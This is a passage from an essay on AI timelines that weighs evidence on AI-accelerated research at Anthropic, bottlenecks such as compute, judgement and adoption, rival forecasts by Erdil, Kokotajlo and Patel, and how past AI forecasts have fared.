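Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes faster growth in experiment compute as another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major factor, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Giving researchers more chips for experiments is more worthwhile when they are more productive, so it would be odd if Anthropic had not done so. Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model to calculate that twice the usual amount of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That would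 leave about 1.5x of the measured 1.9x to be explained by AI and everything else. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much experiment compute it has added, so this possibility leaves a gap in the public case but does not refute it.

Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers worked 7x as fast with AI would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up the AI. Few researchers would agree to that trade. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli converts both answers to an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

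These answers probably understate the total effect of AI, because OpenAI's staff were comparing the newest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. They also work at a different company from Anthropic's staff. But asking people what they would give up is better than asking how many times faster they feel, and Anthropic's staff might well give lower figures if asked the same question.

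Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks in the second half of 2026. This is also hard to explain if AI's help with research now decides which company leads, because a laboratory with weaker internal models should then have fallen further behind. DeepMind's own figures on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models.

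The step from automating AI research to automating other fields has the least evidence behind it. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, and Tadepalli points out that its findings have no bearing on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at law or medicine. People with long timelines often doubt that it would, because data from those fields may be slow to collect. Someone who held that view before November has no reason to drop it now.

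ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimated how much the doubt matters by splitting research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own result. If it improves at the second by only half a standard deviation, the date is February 2029. The half is an assumption, not a measurement. Still, METR's tests have found AI weakest at work that needs judgement, so a slower rate for the second skill is reasonable, and it delays the milestone by 20 months.

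Some people who take the evidence seriously don't go as far as the group does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the shift was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months before METR confirmed it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% but, assuming no slowdown, would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

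## Looking for what could slow progress down

The November forecasts assume that the recent speed-up will continue. People with longer timelines mostly accept that AI writes code very well, but they doubt that everything else research depends on will speed up along with coding.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes 80% of a job ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% alone. A job of 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the first part and 20 for the second, so the whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, so it can never go more than five times as fast. Amdahl's law gives these results for other shares:

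| Share AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

As long as people still do a fifth of the work, increasing the speedup on AI's part from 10x to 100x raises the overall speedup only from 3.6x to 4.8x. An engineer finishing a week's coding in a morning is therefore weak evidence that research will soon go ten times as fast.

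The usual reply is that the automated share of the work grows over time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which show that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. But going from 80% to 95% raises the maximum speedup from 5x to 20x, and full automation removes the limit. This kind of bottleneck could therefore hold progress back for years and then give way within months.

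Amdahl's law also assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of work. Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, which put labour uplift at about 2.5x, can be used to test this. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the other half was a strict bottleneck. With infinitely fast coding, they could spend all their time on the other half, so they would do twice as much research and need only twice as much code, but they actually wrote eight times as much.

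A strong but not quite strict bottleneck is harder to rule out. If researchers had cut coding from 50% to 17% of their time, they would have had to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. Kwa doubts that either the cut in coding time or the speedup was that large, and concludes that code can partly substitute for other work. For example, a researcher might run five experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

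That conclusion holds only if the extra code was worth writing. People may write more because it has become easy or fun, or because their managers count it. One engineer who works with coding agents replied to Kwa that the limit is now product ideas, and that the team tests more of them but finds good ones about as often as before. After Kwa corrects for wordier code, people still write 4.4 times as much. The strict bottleneck could still hold, but only if more than half of that code were nearly worthless, which would be a lot of waste.

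### Experiments, chips and power

Even if AI did all the research labour, experiments would still need compute. A software intelligence explosion is the feedback loop running on better algorithms alone, with no extra chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, calls limited compute the best objection to it.

How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. The Cobb–Douglas formulas used to estimate uplift put no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. A stricter formula does:

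speed of algorithmic progress = 1 / (*w*/*C* + (1 − *w*)/*L*)

*C* is experiment compute and *L* is labour, both relative to a normal year, and *w* is the weight of experiments. If *C* stays at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the speed above 1/*w*. The maximum speed is 2x if *w* is a half and 4x if it is a quarter.

METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI has made algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast. If that is right, a ceiling of 2x on this speed-up is already too low, but a ceiling of 4x is still possible. With a 4x ceiling, a labour uplift of 4.5x would produce the 2.4x speed-up, and unlimited labour would add only a further factor of 1.7. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches much the same view without the formula. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists believe in, but that compute could still become a constraint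 a bit later, which Davidson always found more plausible.

Even the 2.4x may overstate AI's contribution. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that Anthropic raised its experiment compute in proportion to AI's uplift. Under that assumption, labour would supply only 55% of the combined gain in Greenblatt's formula, which would cut AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to about 44%. If Anthropic did raise compute this way, some of the acceleration came from moving chips out of other uses, which can continue only while there are chips left to move.

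The obvious way for AI companies to free up chips for research is to use fewer of them to serve customers. In ten of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held, researchers described a trade-off between these two uses. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But in ten interviews, researchers also mentioned financial pressure to release models, which companies face because they need revenue and investors to pay for the next chips.

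The supply of new chips can't keep growing at the present rate for long either. If Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute kept growing fourfold a year from nearly $10 billion, it would reach about $640 billion a quarter after three years, or about 8% of the present quarterly output of the US economy. Power may run short sooner. Patel argued in Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, an interview from before he changed his mind, that fourfold annual growth in compute would run out of energy between 2028 and 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow or halt progress before 2030, but they can equally imagine progress continuing at its present rate or accelerating dramatically.

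These limits matter most for forecasts beyond 2030. Growth in training compute accounts for roughly half of progress, so if it stopped, the pace would roughly halve even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because there would be fewer new chips for experiments. If AI can replace researchers in 2028, it will arrive while chips are still plentiful. If it hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, each further year will probably bring less progress than the last, which is a good reason for a forecast to have a long late tail.

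Training also takes time, however fast the researchers think. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues that AI reasons 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but gains deep new skills only when a company builds the next model, which takes weeks to months. If each model takes six weeks, a company can build only eight in a year, one after another.

The main reply is that AI can find ways to use less compute. It can test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early, and learn from past experiments instead of repeating them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an experiment that trains a model to a given ability needs a third as much compute a year later. But Davidson points out that some algorithms may show their advantage only in very large models, so researchers can't discover them with small experiments.

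METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. METR had access to internal data that the sceptics lack, so its findings should carry weight in forecasts for 2027. They matter much less for the early 2030s, when money and electricity are likely to become the main constraints.

### Judgement that is slow to learn

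Reinforcement learning requires evaluating every attempt. Tests can evaluate a bug fix within a minute, but evaluating a line of research may take six months and a large training run. If each evaluation costs $1 million of compute, ten thousand cost $10 billion. AI could therefore become superb at carrying out research while remaining mediocre at choosing which research to do, which would delay superhuman AI researchers until there is a cheaper way to train that skill.

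Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, made the related objection that someone has to define a score worth improving before anyone can improve it. Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI, because it means turning vague aims into measures that a model can't score well on without meeting those aims.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures of learning ability already exist. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to help with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works well for generating images.

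Wu's objection also applies to data, since somebody has to produce the examples that teach judgement. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the public training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in initial training than better model designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in any other field, so an AI that replaced them presumably could too.

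Patel's answer is convincing for initial training, where prediction error is easy to measure and hard to fake, but less so for the abilities that current models lack. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do the job of a video editor, and there is no obvious score for good editing. Kinniment and colleagues also found models much weaker at designing measures than at coding.

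### Ideas getting harder to find

An explosion requires AI's research ability to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Davidson divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The last stage weakens as ideas get harder to find. Davidson thinks the recent evidence on that stage mildly supports the case for an explosion, because some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

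If AI added little labour and the company's other inputs grew as usual, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which means ideas became easier to find. People who doubt AI's contribution have to accept this, but they can reply that reinforcement learning opened up a batch of easy ideas that will run out.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, already listed these worries: limited compute for experiments, dependence on the work people still do, and new ideas becoming harder to find. Aschenbrenner judged that none would definitely slow things down, and expected automated research to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year. The doubling at Anthropic is far short of that, but people there still do much of the research, so the prediction remains untested.

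METR's report persuaded Davidson strongly that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately that an explosion will follow, which he thinks "could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Erdil's case for 2040

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who previously helped run Epoch AI, makes one of the best-informed cases for expecting slower progress. In April 2025 he and a colleague told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. By November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50%.

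Erdil attributes most of the difference to the software-only loop. For the explosion to happen, AI would have to keep getting more out of fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. It would have to improve by many factors of ten before progress fizzled out, and fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence in this, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

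Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, to disappear fairly quickly once that happens. Erdil's evidence that these weaknesses are hard to fix comes from years when human researchers were working on them. But Kokotajlo's reply also assumes a strong feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which is the point in dispute.

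Erdil still expects AI to progress. He thinks that in 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Both men also think a 20% chance of an explosion by 2029 is high enough that governments need a serious plan.

### Why mathematics changed Patel's mind

Patel used to be more sceptical. For about a year and a half he had argued that models are held back by their inability to learn as people do, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

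AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

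The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities. He argues that they matter even less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and care little about theory. Working through thousands of modest ideas would be very profitable in machine learning, even if it would make for tedious mathematics. His example is the transformer, whose main ingredient, attention, was known before the 2017 paper that introduced the design. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined the transformer's parts two years earlier.

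This is a good answer to the claim that AI needs genius before it can speed up research. It does little to answer Erdil, because checking an idea about training requires a training run. A model can attempt a million proofs and keep the one that works because each takes almost no resources to check, but it can't attempt a million large experiments.

Solving problems faster may not guarantee progress in mathematics. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) tells a story, explicitly not a prediction, in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics but the field stalls. The story begins with a huge increase in the number of results.

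### Laboratories, trials and factories

Outside AI research, more of the work takes time that thinking can't shorten. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test. If AI found it in an afternoon, development would still take about eight years instead of twelve, making it only 1.5 times as fast.

Speeding up the early stages of research can move the bottleneck to testing and checking. If AI lets a laboratory come up with three times as many hypotheses, but the laboratory can't test any more than before, discoveries will come hardly any faster unless AI also helps choose which hypotheses to test.

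AI can reduce some of these delays without making any single test faster. If one drug candidate in ten succeeds, a company needs ten sets of trials for each success. If AI picked candidates well enough for one in three to succeed, the company would need only three. Robots could run more laboratory experiments at once, and simulations could replace some of them. None of this helps much in testing whether a treatment prevents a disease ten years later.

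Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They argue that developing better methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely used are separate steps, each with its own limits on speed. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Self-driving cars improved slowly because developers had to collect experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations and regulators to keep adoption slow where errors would have serious consequences, no matter how capable the models become.

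Their view is persuasive about hospitals, courts and factories, but less so about AI research, where the developers are also the users and a failed experiment injures nobody. Someone could accept nearly all of it and still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 and the rest of the economy to take many years to catch up.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of them, and that for most kinds of work the only supply is slow, expensive contact with the real world. An AI confined to a data centre might become excellent at AI research but remain a poor surgeon or negotiator. On this view, top-expert-dominating AI cannot arrive until companies use AI across the economy, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would hold back AI's abilities as well as its effects.

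Patel once held a version of this view and wrote of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He now argues that each generation of models has been better than the last at nearly everything, even though researchers improved them mostly by working on AI itself. If automated research compressed all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, he expects the resulting model to learn new jobs about as flexibly as a person does. It would still need experience, but perhaps no more than a new employee needs.

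## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Both sides of the argument about bottlenecks have made forecasts before, and many of the target dates have passed. AI forecasts go back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would pass for human about 30% of the time in a short typed conversation.

### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

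Many of the predicted dates were fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions (34 of 95) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check. The data did not fit the old joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

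Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and some people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. He found that 54% of the predictions from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups therefore seem to differ, but the data are sparse and cannot show which group is more accurate.

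The old predictions could also be tested for only one kind of error. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was too early, but no prediction could yet be shown to be too late.

The predicted wait has shortened in recent forecasts, whereas a forecast that stays twenty years away for decades deserves suspicion. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

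Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason for doubt, which still applies. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. People forecasting human-level AI can't learn this until it arrives, though they do get feedback on questions about the next few years.

### The tournament of 2022

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI:

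| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been too low on all four forecasts, so the errors are not independent. But the participants were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

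Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but that average can hide a real difference on AI. On the olympiad question, the experts gave the correct outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, yet both groups' Brier scores would be very poor, at 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate, but still no better than the rule. This fits the conclusion in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) that models tend to outperform expert judgement. However, the rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

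### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey on the website AI Digest produced better forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most heard about the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025.

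| Test | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered later gave much higher figures.

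Some errors came from outdated starting points. The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. They also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times that figure, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Growth of 3.4 times from there would have given $22 billion, so the old figure may account for about half of the error, measured as a ratio.

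Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

### Underestimates since 2025

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, in August 2025, so the comparison includes Todd's own answers.

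| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

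Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. On FrontierMath, Todd had not expected a score like 94% until about 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though not by much. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

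Todd did better on other questions. The forecast that the 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, though a revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Todd scored only five formal forecasts, so they are a weak test of one person's skill, but both clear misses predicted much slower progress than actually occurred.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey but has underestimated AI progress at least twice. In her 2020 report, she assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her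 January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

That correction may have gone too far. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original forecast, though METR used a new and harder set of tasks.

### Thirty years of mathematics in two

The largest error concerns mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers for its 2024 round. According to Todd, their median estimate in December of that year was that AI would first solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after that estimate, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

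A median date leaves a 50% chance of the event coming sooner, so it doesn't show on its own how surprised the researchers should have been. The combined 2023 forecasts for HLMI give some idea. They reached a 10% chance in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so the wait until the 10% date was about a sixth of the wait until the 50% date. If the answers about mathematics followed the same pattern, the researchers would have given a 10% chance by about the end of 2029, and a smaller chance by 2026.

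Other forecasters did little better. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Murphy and colleagues reported that the LEAP experts gave a 60% chance by 2040, which looks sensible by comparison, though that forecast also covered AI that only gave substantial help. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

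In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could put a date on. They argued that people can predict "grind" fairly well, because it depends on the amount of work, but can't predict insight. They recommended much wider error bars for anything that needs insight. Their example turned out to be a good one, although people usually take such uncertainty as a reason to expect a longer wait.

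### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its authors to measure how closely events were following it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and by August the estimate was 70% to 90%.

The February figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures.

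The individual results varied a lot:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

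Revenue later exceeded the scenario's forecast by a wider margin. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

In the scenario, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year, after about 33 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the two events would come after 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group has since come to expect much faster progress because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

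The scenario's political forecasts have held up less well. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario has China combining its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, also did better on technology than on politics. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But the large surge in AI propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted did not happen, and the internet did not split into separate ideological versions.

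Nardo argues that this weakness will matter more from now on, because governments and the public have begun to react to AI. A forecaster can extend a trend in test scores but has no similar trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate. The AI Futures Project assumes that no government intervenes instead of forecasting whether one will, so its good record on technical forecasts is little evidence that the assumption will hold.

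### Forecasts that came too early

Some famous forecasts erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent ones, of which five had reached a verdict by September. The only success was a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
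- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The success rate of one in five doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. But three of the four failures came from people who run AI companies, so Todd's rule of allowing them up to 18 months instead of six gives some of their bolder claims too much credit. Musk's forecast is nearly a year overdue.

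Hinton made a different kind of error. He treated a prediction about one task as a prediction about an occupation, but radiologists do more than read scans. He also ignored adoption. Hospitals can't replace radiologists as soon as a program reads scans well.

### Where the errors came from

Todd blames two mistakes for forecasts that underestimated AI progress. The first was treating every percentage point on a test as the same amount of progress. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 32% after two years, but someone who saw the first rise and added two points every six months would expect 10%.

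A score above 50% can't double, so odds are a better way to measure progress at high scores. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25, the same as going from 10% to 20%. The last few points before 100% are hard to gain by this measure, which may be part of why the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

Todd's second mistake was expecting a return to the older trend. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the two rates. If the faster trend continues, the error in such a forecast grows quickly. Over 21 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 57-fold. A forecast halfway between them, counted in doublings, is 21-fold, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. Hedging was reasonable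 at the time and would have worked well if growth had slowed. Forecasters who now assume that the fast trend will last could overestimate progress if it slows.

Vague wording causes problems for both forecasters and the people who score their forecasts. Someone who said in 2000 that AI would arrive "during this century" might have meant 2050 or 2100, and Armstrong and Sotala had to decide which. The phrase "joining the workforce" is almost as vague.

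People can misjudge even a carefully worded question if they consider only part of it. The AI Digest respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high" during 2025, which it did. A model could qualify for that rating by helping an expert invent a new kind of threat or by helping a beginner make a known one. Epoch AI found that many respondents had argued against the first possibility and underestimated the second.

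### From test scores to automated research

A good record of forecasting test scores is a limited guide to who is right about the date of full automation. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who could predict the same score on every test and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thinks the tests capture less of what the work requires. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk.

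RE-Bench shows how large the gap between benchmark performance and automating real research can be. METR created it to measure the automation of AI research, and a score of 1 matches a solution by an expert engineer. AI passed that score in 2025, as the AI Digest respondents expected, yet people still do much of the research at AI companies. The benchmark's tasks give quick, clear feedback and have the AI work on one problem at a time, while researchers at a company have to work on many things at once across millions of lines of code.

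Time horizons have a similar weakness, because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a researcher. Planned Obsolescence suggests that 80 hours might be enough if long projects divide cleanly into shorter jobs, but also that dividing up a six-month project could itself take two months. A forecaster could predict the horizon perfectly and still not know whether 80 hours is enough.

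Cotra treated the two questions separately in her own forecasts. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters told her this was too high. A month later she had more than quadrupled her time horizon forecast, but she kept the 10% estimate because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

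## Combining the estimates into one probability distribution

The methods described so far give dates from 2027 to 2116. Anyone planning around them needs one curve showing the chance that AI will have reached a chosen milestone by each year. A forecaster can base an initial curve on how long people have been trying to reach the milestone, then adjust it for evidence about AI itself and for what other forecasters think.

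### Starting from a base rate

Most accounts date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Researchers have aimed at human-level AI ever since without reaching it, and the simplest forecast uses only that fact. Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then

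*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With 70 years of failure behind us and a forecast for the next ten, that is 10/81, or 12%.

The rule starts out far too optimistic, and seventy years without success have not fully corrected for that. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

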